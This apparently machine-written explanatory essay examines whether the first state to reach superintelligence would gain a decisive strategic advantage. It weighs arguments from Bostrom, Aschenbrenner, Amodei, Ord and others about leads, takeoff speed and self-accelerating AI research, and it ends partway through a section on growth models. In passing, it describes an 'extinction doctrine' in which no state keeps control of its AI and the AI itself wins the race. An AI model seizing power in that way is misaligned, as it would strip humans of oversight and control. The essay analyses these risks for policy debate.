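# Decisive strategic advantage: would the first state to reach superintelligence dominate the rest, and does a race follow?

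## The claim and the argument that rests on it

An actor has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Mateusz of the research group Convergence Analysis quotes his definition in a forum post from early 2025. An actor can have a DSA without ever using it. The actor could be a state, a company or an AI system, but most of the current debate is about the United States and China.

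In that debate, the argument for a race starts from the forecast that AI far more capable than people may arrive within years, and concludes that the United States should race to build it before China does. The conclusion rests on the claim that the first state to get there would gain a military and economic edge that no rival could undo. Someone who accepts the forecast but rejects this claim still has reasons to take AI seriously, but those reasons are different and support a different policy.

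### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are ahead of frogs or fieldmice. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many forecasters now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it already exists.

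An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. AI systems help to write the code and run the experiments that produce the next generation, which then does the same work better and faster. The loop can extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that this process is starting across the industry. If it runs far enough, one country's lead of a few months over another could become a large gap in capability.

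A lead is the calendar time between the first actor reaching a capability and the next one reaching it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts the American lead over Chinese developers at about six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if the Chinese developers could not follow the American ones. The difference is the benefit of being a fast follower, an actor that reaches the frontier soon after the leader by copying, stealing or rediscovering.

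*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), an essay critical of the race narrative, lists twelve things in which a country can lead, among them cyber offence, robotics, manufacturing and technical education, and points out that one country need not lead in all of them. In Bauschard's example, the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China runs AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. China's lead would then be in diffusion, which is the spread of a technology to other countries and its adoption through an economy or military.

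Second-strike capability is the ability to answer a nuclear attack with devastating retaliation. States protect it by hiding part of their arsenal, such as on submarines or mobile launchers, so that a first strike cannot destroy every weapon. An enemy that threatens such a state's survival risks being destroyed in retaliation.

### Three strengths of the claim

People who talk of an AI advantage over China can mean advantages of very different sizes. The smallest is an economic edge, where the leading state grows faster than the others, sells them what they cannot make, and outspends them on research and arms. Its rivals become relatively poor, but they keep their governments and armed forces and can refuse its demands.

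Sub-nuclear dominance is superiority that subdues rivals while nuclear deterrence still holds. A state with it would win almost any conventional or cyber contest and could probably get its way on many questions by threat alone. But it could not overthrow a nuclear-armed government without risking its own cities.

Strategic monopoly is superiority that also cancels rivals' nuclear deterrents. To reach it, the leading state must be able to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them, or to stop whatever the enemy launches. The phrase appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes its claim that a state with such a monopoly "could reshape world affairs on its own terms".

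Against a nuclear-armed rival, only strategic monopoly clearly meets Bostrom's definition. A country that can still destroy the leader's capital is not completely dominated, however badly it would lose a war at sea. Weaker forms of advantage could develop into strategic monopoly, since a state that outgrows everyone for long enough can buy a great deal of military research, but that claim needs its own evidence. One army's crushing defeat of another is not evidence that a state could disable a rival's nuclear missile submarines, and a forecast of fast growth is not direct evidence that it could do either.

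Mateusz sets a higher bar for a decisive strategic advantage than Bostrom does. On his account, advocates of racing mean the power to impose American values on other countries at an acceptable moral cost, and to make that influence last. He describes several positions that fall short of this. The United States might be certain of eventually winning a war against China and its partners but still suffer sizable losses, or it might have the strongest hand in every negotiation without being able to dictate terms. Either would still be an enormous advantage by historical standards.

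### The race argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the case for racing looks like this:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. The first state to reach superintelligence will gain a DSA over all others.
3. A rival's DSA would be intolerable.
4. Racing raises a state's chance of being first, at an acceptable cost.
5. Therefore, the state should race.

Advocates seldom lay out the argument this fully. Mateusz observes that people usually go straight to discussing whether to race and assume the rest. He divides the argument into four theses. The theoretical DSA-AI thesis is that some possible AI technology, however hard it would be to build, would give one of today's superpowers a DSA. The beneficial US hegemony thesis is that, other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to be the first country with a DSA. The practical DSA-AI thesis is that the United States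 can get such AI in present circumstances, soon enough to justify the investment. The race thesis is that trying to get it remains the best bet for American values even if the attempt provokes a hostile response from China or America's allies.

His version makes two things clearer than the numbered list does. One is how little the theoretical thesis commits anyone to. A reader can grant that superintelligence would overpower a country with present-day technology and still doubt premise 2, because the first state to reach superintelligence may instead face a rival whose own superintelligence is seven months younger. Premise 2 holds only if the leader can turn its AI into working means of dominance before the follower catches up, so the time this takes (the conversion time) has to be shorter than the lead. Much of the disagreement over the race argument is about whether it would be shorter.

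The other concerns motive. A government could find a Chinese DSA intolerable without wanting one for itself or anyone else. Such a government has a reason to prevent every DSA, by agreement if possible, and will turn to racing only if it believes that prevention will fail. Advocates of racing commonly believe it will fail. Mateusz reports that their usual defence is that China would race whatever the United States did.

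Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines, one of which, the dominance doctrine, contains the DSA premise in three steps. First, AI takes over most AI research, and any lead then grows at an increasing rate until nobody can close it. Second, the leader uses its AI to develop drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, defences against nuclear missiles, and factories that multiply output. Third, it uses the resulting military superiority, by threat or by force, to shut down all other AI programmes, which makes its position permanent. Any of these steps could fail. An insurmountable lead in AI research might not produce a weapon that defeats submarines, and a state with such a weapon might not dare to use it.

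Their taxonomy also reveals an unstated assumption in the numbered argument, that the state that builds superintelligence keeps control of it. People who hold what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine agree with the dominance doctrine about the speed and extent of AI progress, but they expect no state to keep control, so the AI would win the race and all states would lose. Those who hold the remaining view, the replacement doctrine, expect AI to take over a great deal of human work but not to produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others. Critics of the DSA premise therefore think it overestimates either what AI will do or what governments will be able to do with it. Amadori and colleagues add that many experts hedge across the categories, so they don't divide neatly into camps.

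### The argument without the DSA premise

If the first state to reach superintelligence gained a good deal but not a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), the argument's other premises could still be true: superintelligence is near, a rival's DSA would be intolerable, and racing raises the chance of being first. But the conclusion would no longer follow, because being second would not mean that the rival has a DSA.

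Countries still have many reasons to act. One that falls behind in AI may lose markets and skilled people, and may face cyberattacks it cannot detect and weapons it cannot match. Despite his criticism, Bauschard thinks it would be reckless for the United States to abandon AI development and hope that its adversaries follow, and he wants democracies to keep competitive cyber defences, autonomous systems and industry. These are reasons to compete, but they favour spending on adopting AI quickly and defending against its use by others at least as much as on reaching any particular milestone first.

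Without the DSA premise, the race has no finish line. Suppose one country reaches some capability in March and another reaches it in October. Under the premise, the slower country may permanently lose everything because of those seven months. If the premise is false, it only goes seven months without the better products, weapons and intelligence its rival has, which could be very damaging in a war but which it can recover from in peacetime. The value of being ahead then grows gradually with the size of the lead, instead of jumping from nothing to world dominance.

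Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher and the best-known advocate of the premise, draws the same contrast. His June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, says that Western leadership in technologies such as stealth or hypersonic missiles is highly desirable "but not strictly necessary", since a country can fall behind on one or two and make up for it elsewhere. He argues that superintelligence is different. Without the DSA premise, it would be another technology of this kind, though perhaps a much more important one.

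The claim also affects how much risk a government can justify. If second place means permanent subjection, a government can justify very large risks to avoid it, including thin safety testing and a serious chance of war. The prospects for treaties depend on the claim as well. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety agreement "fanciful" because a state that broke out of it could get months ahead, and a lead of months could mean that the others are "permanently left behind". If a lead of months doesn't become permanent, a state gains much less by cheating on an agreement, and inspectors have more time to catch it.

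Some dangers remain even if the premise is false. Mateusz notes that an AI system might be able to wreck or take over human civilisation without being able to tilt the world order reliably towards one government. He also describes a danger that the race's critics tend to miss, in which both sides race for a DSA that neither can get and end up in a stand-off like the Cold War, but with more destructive weapons.

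A defender of racing can fairly reply that the DSA premise matters even if it is uncertain. A prudent government will not ignore a one-in-ten chance that the first state to reach superintelligence will dominate the rest for good. But this is a different argument from the numbered one. Anyone who makes it has to weigh that chance of subjection against the chances of war and of losing control of the AI, and the conclusion depends on figures that the original argument didn't need. It therefore matters a good deal how people word the premise, and exactly where they put a "could" or a "likely".

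### Who makes the claim, and how firmly

Aschenbrenner asserts the claim at all three strengths. He states without qualification that those who have superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He finds it plausible that economic growth could reach tens of percent a year, and expects the leader's output to dwarf that of others within a decade at most. His model for conventional war is the Gulf War of 1991. He credits the US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq, whose army was the fourth largest in the world. The ground war took 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He writes that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence "could mean" an equally decisive advantage, because AI would compress a century of military progress into less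 than a decade. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison illustrates dominance only below the nuclear level.

He still goes further. In Situational Awareness he says it "seems likely" that superintelligence would let its owner destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively, which is strategic monopoly. He then says it is "plausible" that, given a rapid intelligence explosion, a lead of mere months would be decisive. His confidence drops from "will" to "seems likely" to "plausible" as the claim becomes stronger and the lead shorter, although in between he also says without hedging that "a couple years of lead" would mean "complete dominance". He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow progress, but answers that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike advances.

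His most important qualification is that the American lead he wants to protect would vanish without drastic changes in policy. He expects Western laboratories to be well ahead by default, but he thinks their security is so poor that China could steal the key algorithms, or the finished AI itself, and start its own intelligence explosion. China could also build power stations and computing clusters faster than the United States. He also wants some of the lead used for safety. If the lead is healthy, the United States could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

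Amodei put forward a gentler version, which he called an "entente strategy", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he credited the idea to a draft from the RAND research institute. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to advanced chips. It would then offer other countries a share in the economic benefits if they supported democracy, with superior military power behind the offer. Amadori and colleagues quote the strategy's central claim, which is hedged: the democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", which "could optimistically" lead to an "eternal 1991". In 1991 the United States had no conventional equal, but the nuclear arsenal of the collapsing Soviet Union was intact. An eternal 1991 would therefore be lasting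 sub-nuclear dominance shared among allies, which is not a DSA in Bostrom's sense.

The claim reached an official document in the same year. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Rendall and colleagues and Mateusz both quote this passage. The recommendation is unhedged. It names AGI as the goal, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument concerns superintelligence, and it leaves readers to infer what the winner would gain from the comparison with the wartime atomic bomb project. Mateusz relays the journalist Garrison Lovely's criticism that the report gave no evidence for its claims that the Chinese government intends to build AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

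Amodei has since used stronger language. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in June 2026, he wrote that AI will probably become every country's "dominant source of military and economic power" if it comes anywhere near what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He imagined a virtual population of 100 million, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research, among other tasks. He wrote that a nation three years behind could be in the position of medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. That lead is longer than the months in Aschenbrenner's boldest passage, and the comparison is about how a battle would go. His stated aim for the coalition also falls short of world domination. He wants to put democracies in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, with every member state keeping authority over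 its own affairs.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, three months later, combines the fear of a Chinese lead with a call to slow down. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger. Even if Chinese projects avoided losing control of their AI, they would "be in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He does not hedge this claim with a "could" or say how long the lead would have to be. He also asks developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models, because he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He reconciles the two positions by arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Amodei (2026) takes the same view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, where he writes that democracies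 "must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and must also slow down enough to get through the most dangerous stretch safely. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

So believing something like the DSA premise does not by itself commit a person to maximum speed. Amodei accepts that second place would be intolerable but denies that coming first is worth any sacrifice, so he disputes premise 4 of the numbered argument.

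Politicians have been blunter than either essayist. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins". In the same month, The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying of a Chinese lead that "Nothing else would matter." Neither remark allows for a lead that is useful but not decisive.

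According to *Transformer*, three beliefs became popular together in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release in late 2022: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. Washington's efforts to slow China came to focus on China's access to advanced chips. The article also says that defence contractors and AI companies gained contracts and lighter regulation from talk of a race, and that Aschenbrenner, shortly after publishing his essays, started an investment fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. These interests help to explain why the claim spread but do not bear on whether it is true, and *Transformer* acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

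Bauschard objects that Amodei's essay does not explain how a better model would lead to military domination. He grants that AI matters to national power, and that a specific gap, such as cyberattacks that one side can launch and the other cannot detect or recover from, would be a serious strategic advantage. But drones, for example, also need minerals, components, energy, factories, trained engineers and units that know how to use them. He argues that someone who predicts domination should be able to specify the capability, whether the leader can deploy it at scale, whether it beats the other side's countermeasures, and whether it will outlast the next model release.

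## Theory: how a lead of months could become dominance

Defenders of the DSA premise have an answer to Bauschard's question of how a better model would lead to military domination. In an intelligence explosion, they argue, each month brings progress that used to take several, so a rival that stays the same few months behind falls much further behind in capability. The leader then uses its better AI to produce weapons, cyber tools or industrial output that the rival cannot match in time. The step from a fixed time lag to a wider capability gap is simple arithmetic, but it is much less certain that an intelligence explosion would happen, or that the leader could turn its better AI into such an advantage before the rival caught up.

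### From a calendar lead to a capability gap

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) imagines that AI makes AI research ten times faster and changes nothing else about it. A four-month lead would then amount to 40 months of progress at today's pace, though the follower would still reach the leader's current level in four months. Ord thinks self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely because it widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

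Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that fairly small differences in technical skill between developers could lead to large gaps in capability and power. They offer this as a possible consequence and don't derive it from their model, which has no rival developers.

The 40-month figure assumes that the follower's research also speeds up tenfold, four months after the leader's. If the follower instead cannot automate its research at all, then after a year the leader has made 120 months of progress at today's pace and the follower has made 12. Including the original four-month lead, the gap is 112 months, so the follower would need more than nine years to reach the leader's present position. This is the runaway lead that the dominance doctrine predicts. But something has to keep the follower from automating for that whole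 year, even though it was only four months from doing so when the leader began. A severe shortage of chips might be enough.

If the follower stays the same number of months behind, progress must be very fast for a lead of months to amount to a gap like the 20 to 30 years in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War comparison. At ten times today's pace, the leader would need to be two to three years ahead. With a four-month lead, progress would have to run at 60 to 90 times today's pace. These figures also treat a month of progress in AI as a month of progress in weapons, which is right only if the leader can quickly turn AI advances into better weapons.

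### The condition on conversion time

The conversion time must be shorter than both the lead and the time rivals need to react, whether by stopping the leader without catching up or by protecting themselves.

Suppose turning a lead into dominance would take 24 months at today's pace. A four-month lead would then be enough only if AI made this more than six times faster, since 24 ÷ 6 = 4. If rivals could react within two months, AI would have to make it more than twelve times faster.

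AI could speed up the work of turning an AI lead into weapons much less than it speeds up AI research. Suppose it made AI research ten times faster but weapons development only twice as fast. A four-month lead would then equal 40 months of AI progress at today's pace, but weapons that now take two years to develop would still take one. If the leader began developing them at once, the follower would reach the level of AI the leader had at the start eight months before the weapons were ready.

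It also matters whether AI speeds up every part of the conversion. If some of the 24 months are for work that AI cannot shorten, such as waiting for a factory, the rest has to fit into whatever remains of the lead:

| Months that AI cannot shorten | Other months of work | Speed-up needed on the other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | more than 6 times |
| 2 | 22 | more than 11 times |
| 3 | 21 | more than 21 times |
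| 4 | 20 | no speed-up is enough |

How long the slowest step takes can matter more than how intelligent the AI is. A state with a four-month lead can't turn it into dominance before rivals catch up if one necessary step always takes four months.

The condition is slightly too strict because it treats the follower as safe from the moment its AI matches the leader's. The follower still has to build defences with that AI, and if this takes a month, the leader has five months instead of four. Wu (2022) argues in a student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, that the extra time will usually be short, because a rival needs only enough technology to block domination, and that takes less time than dominating. This sounds right for many weapons but need not hold for all of them. If defences took as long to build as the weapons, the leader would always have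 four months in which its rivals had no defence against its weapons, however long conversion took. Dominance would then depend on whether the leader could subdue its rivals in that time.

How long rivals have to react depends on when they find out about the leader's capability. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes public capabilities, which a state can reveal and still use, from covert ones, which rivals would neutralise if they knew about them. Nuclear weapons are public, and their owner can get its way by threat alone. A covert capability gives rivals less time to react, but the leader has to attack to gain anything from it, and the attack takes time to work. In Wu's example, an AI can hack into a rival's systems but needs a while to gain full control of them, and the rival may find a way to resist in the meantime.

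### Which steps resist speeding up

AI can speed up design and programming most easily, because many copies can work at once and test their ideas in software. Factories are harder to speed up. Ord surveys the loops through which AI might improve itself. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and developing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects AI to shorten each of these by a substantial factor, but only down to a minimum time that no amount of intelligence removes. The same is probably true of plants that make missiles or aircraft.

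Testing is slow for a related reason. Pimpale notes that a new "wonderweapon" may need a lot of power and physical experiments, and may not work in the field as it did in development. Better simulations would reduce the number of trials. But a state that intends to attack a nuclear power needs to be very sure its weapon works, and the more novel the weapon, the less the state can rely on old data to check the simulation.

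Deployment comes last and involves the most people. Rendall and colleagues report the sceptics' point that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Armed forces also have to fit a new weapon into their existing equipment and train units to use it.

Wu illustrates the whole delay with the atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the United States tested the first bomb on 16 July 1945, at least six and a half years later. Doing the same in four months would require working nearly 20 times faster. The comparison is slightly biased against the DSA premise, because several of those years passed before the United States made a full effort. A government that already expected a decisive weapon would start sooner and could build factories before its AI had finished the design.

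Another reason to expect conversion to lag behind AI research is that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. A developer's algorithms could therefore improve at an accelerating rate while its AI progressed slowly in messier work, which includes most of the work of running a weapons programme. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter in the wider economy. They think an acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term than one in broad capabilities, though they allow that it might spill over, for example if a narrow system discovered how to make AI learn from far fewer examples.

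### Takeoff speed

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. According to Wu's summary, Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that the speed of takeoff largely determines whether one project pulls ahead of all others. If takeoff is fast enough, the leading project finishes it before the next one begins, and can use its superintelligence to disable its competitors. If takeoff is slow, several projects go through it at the same time.

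If the leader is four months ahead and takeoff lasts two weeks, it has superintelligence for three and a half months before the follower's takeoff begins. If takeoff lasts two years, the two takeoffs overlap for 20 months. The leader's AI is better throughout, but the follower also has strong and rapidly improving AI.

Bostrom gives other reasons to expect a single winner. An AI system doesn't have disloyal employees who take its secrets to a competitor, and its parts can all work towards the same goal. Even a rival that watches the leader closely needs time to switch to the leader's approach. Wu replies that rivals may find the same breakthrough independently, and that they have time to catch up if the leader runs into diminishing returns.

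Pimpale explains why fast takeoff now seems less likely than it did when Bostrom wrote. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, thought AI might improve itself beyond human control in days or even hours. He and others were imagining hand-written programs that could rewrite themselves without the long training that today's models require. Pimpale thinks the current kind of AI would take months to years to become strongly superintelligent, and that this makes a DSA less likely.

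In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed that last inference. By soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with no sudden jump by one project. According to an abstract of the post, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could still be enough. That equals a 30-year lead at the historical pace of change, and he argued that nations had gained a decisive advantage from leads of that size. The leader could stay ahead partly by keeping its innovations to itself.

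Kokotajlo was replying to people who expect progress to be continuous and widely shared. In his paraphrase, many projects grow together and learn from each other through trade and theft. The frontrunner always has rivals that are only slightly less powerful and can form coalitions against it. He says these people often cite Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, tentatively attributes to Christiano the argument that the runners-up will have AI almost as capable as the leader's and can fight back with it. The economist Robin Hanson defended a similar view in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, that AI advances through many innovations that projects share and trade.

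Much of this disagreement depends on whether secrets leak faster when progress is faster. Suppose AI speeds up research tenfold but a rival still takes four months to steal or rediscover the leader's methods. The rival is then 40 months behind at today's pace of progress, as in the earlier example, and is hardly "almost as capable". But if AI also speeds up espionage and imitation tenfold, the lead shrinks to about 12 days, which is only four months of progress at today's pace. Kokotajlo's argument depends on leaks speeding up much less than innovation does. There is no obvious reason why they should, since AI that is good at research and hacking would help the rival as well as the leader.

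In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo called one of the key arguments in his 2019 post "importantly flawed", offered an improved version, and recommended against including the original post in a review of the year's best work. The post is therefore not an established answer to the case for shared progress. The possibility it describes remains open, because gradual progress does not guarantee that projects will stay close together.

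### Whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

All of this assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues regard the philosopher David Thorstad's 2025 paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* as possibly one of the strongest replies. He argues that the hypothesis rests on assumptions about growth that its defenders have not adequately supported. In many fields, good ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out, so better researchers do not necessarily make faster progress.

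Cunningham and colleagues turn this dispute into a condition that researchers can try to measure. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. In their model, better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the search. The economists measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. An acceleration is self-sustaining when

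direct effect of algorithms on discovery + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery) > 1.

If the total is above 1, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%, and growth speeds up. If it is below 1, growth slows unless someone adds more researchers or chips. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so growth would speed up only if AI's help with research raised the total above 1.

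To quantify this condition, they rewrite it as three factors whose product must exceed 1. The first is the return to research effort, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The second is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, which they set at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. The third, the extra research effort from one more point on the index, must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

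Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high, because people tend to overestimate such gains. They conclude that AI research is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way.

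This conclusion is fragile. The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became steadily more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. The threshold also depends heavily on uncertain inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list another estimate, by Anson Ho, that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold each year instead of threefold. Using his figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. If research effort has been growing faster than they assume, the threshold is higher. In a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the economists write that they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

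The evidence about what AI contributes to research is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff moved from chatbots that wrote short pieces of code to agents that write entire files. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. These are a developer's measurements of its own product. METR ran a more independent test, in which six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made it 33 times faster in 82 steps, and each further 1% took them about 16 hours' work. With a budget of up to $10,000, the AI models made only small contributions, The Decoder reports. They started from a highly optimised version, so the test shows how they perform once the easy improvements have been made.

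Even a real acceleration might stop early. If chips are scarce, AI could run out of experiments to learn from. By one estimate, experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs used only 10%. AI might also improve one part of the process until another part limits overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip, which can become at most twice as efficient if it is already 50% efficient. They call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Some better algorithms may also help only in larger training runs, so a leader that discovered them would still have to wait for more chips.

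Ord focuses on the generation time, which is how long each round of improvement takes. The physicist and AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a simple explosion in 1985. If AI researchers run on computers that double in speed in two years, the faster researchers need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord proves that such an explosion requires the generation time to fall towards zero fast enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity.

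He thinks a minimum generation time is very likely. He finds it plausible that growth is exponential at human speed, then accelerates as AI shortens each generation, then becomes exponential again at a much faster rate, and finally levels off. If a generation takes two months, a country with a four-month lead can get two generations ahead, but if a generation takes a week, it can get about 17 ahead. If both countries' AI approaches the same limit, the follower reaches it four months after the leader, and the gap closes. The leader would therefore have to turn its lead into dominance while the gap was still wide.

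A figure like 9% can't settle whether growth will explode, because in Ord's mathematics that depends on the whole future relationship between capability and progress, and the figure covers only a short stretch of it. Ord treats such measurements as limited evidence and would also watch how quickly generation times are falling.

Experts are correspondingly unsure. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked AI researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The typical respondent gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, and the results have hardly changed since 2016. The question covers technology in general, so a speed-up of this size might well include weapons development and meet the sixfold requirement in the earlier example. In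 August 2025, forecasters were more doubtful about a narrower question, whether growth in the effective computing power behind AI would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction.

A DSA does not require a self-sustaining acceleration. A single tenfold speed-up that then stayed constant would turn a four-month lead into a 40-month gap, as in Ord's opening case. Someone who expects the feedback loop to die out can therefore still worry that the leader will dominate, provided the loop lasts long enough to produce a large speed-up and the leader can quickly convert its lead into dominance.

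### Testing a proposed path to dominance

How long it would take to turn a lead into dominance depends on the weapon, so the general argument cannot settle it. For each path by which someone might gain a DSA, Pimpale proposes asking how plausible it is, how mature the technology is, who could use it, what materials it needs, and what countermeasures others could take. Pimpale also proposes asking about the breakout time, which is how long an actor would need to control the superintelligence to succeed.

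Pimpale also changes Bostrom's definition to make the answers easier to judge. An actor has a DSA if it can single-handedly stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while continuing to develop its own. It must also plausibly have the political will to do so. Under this definition, a biological weapon that killed 99% of humanity might give a DSA to a terrorist group but not to a democracy, which would never use it.

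AI may be unable to shorten the parts of the work that depend on physical materials. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons need a laboratory, but cyberweapons need only a computer. A drone swarm would be slow to build because it needs the factories and supply chains that Bauschard describes. A country that already had the factories would have a much shorter breakout time than one that had to build them, even if both had the same AI.

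The question about countermeasures is harder to answer, because the rival's technology is improving too. Pimpale expects early superintelligence to produce technologies that people already foresee and that would otherwise arrive in the next 20 to 50 years. If the leader built a weapon that would normally be 20 years away, a rival with no advanced AI would face it with today's defences. But if both countries were progressing at ten times today's pace and the rival was four months behind, the rival's technology would be nearly 17 years ahead of today's. The rival might still lose, because a gap equal to 40 months of progress at today's pace can matter a great deal in a particular weapon.

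Cyberattack needs the fewest materials and has the shortest breakout time, so it fits most easily into a lead of months. But the defence needs no factories either. A rival that discovers the attack can disconnect systems, restore them from backups and have its own AI look for the flaws the attack exploited. To gain lasting control, the leader would have to do enough damage in the first attack to prevent recovery, or use the disruption to disable something the rival cannot quickly replace. Against a nuclear-armed rival, that would have to include its nuclear forces.

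## Growth models: could one country outgrow all others

A country could also gain a DSA without attacking anyone, if its economy grew so much faster than other countries' economies that it came to produce nearly everything. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could do this. He calls his essay speculative and treats its conclusions as tentative. He considers only the economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

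### When the larger economy pulls away

In recent history economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same percentage rate, their relative sizes never change. An American economy eight times the size of the British one would still be eight times as large a century later.

Davidson thinks that AGI could end this pattern once it automates physical as well as mental work. A country can already reinvest its output in machines, but it cannot buy itself a larger population. With AGI and robots it could turn output into labour, which would produce more output, which would pay for more labour. The growth rate itself would then keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth. Davidson illustrates it with a hyperbolic equation:

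Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

Y0 is the economy's output at the start, t is time, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size raises growth. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Output becomes infinite when k·Y0·t reaches 1. Real output can't be infinite, so the equation can only describe the period before some physical limit slows growth.

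If two economies have the same k but one is twice as large, the larger one diverges to infinity in half the time.

| Share of the time to the larger economy's divergence | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 90% | 20 | 1.82 | 11 |
| 99% | 200 | 1.98 | 101 |

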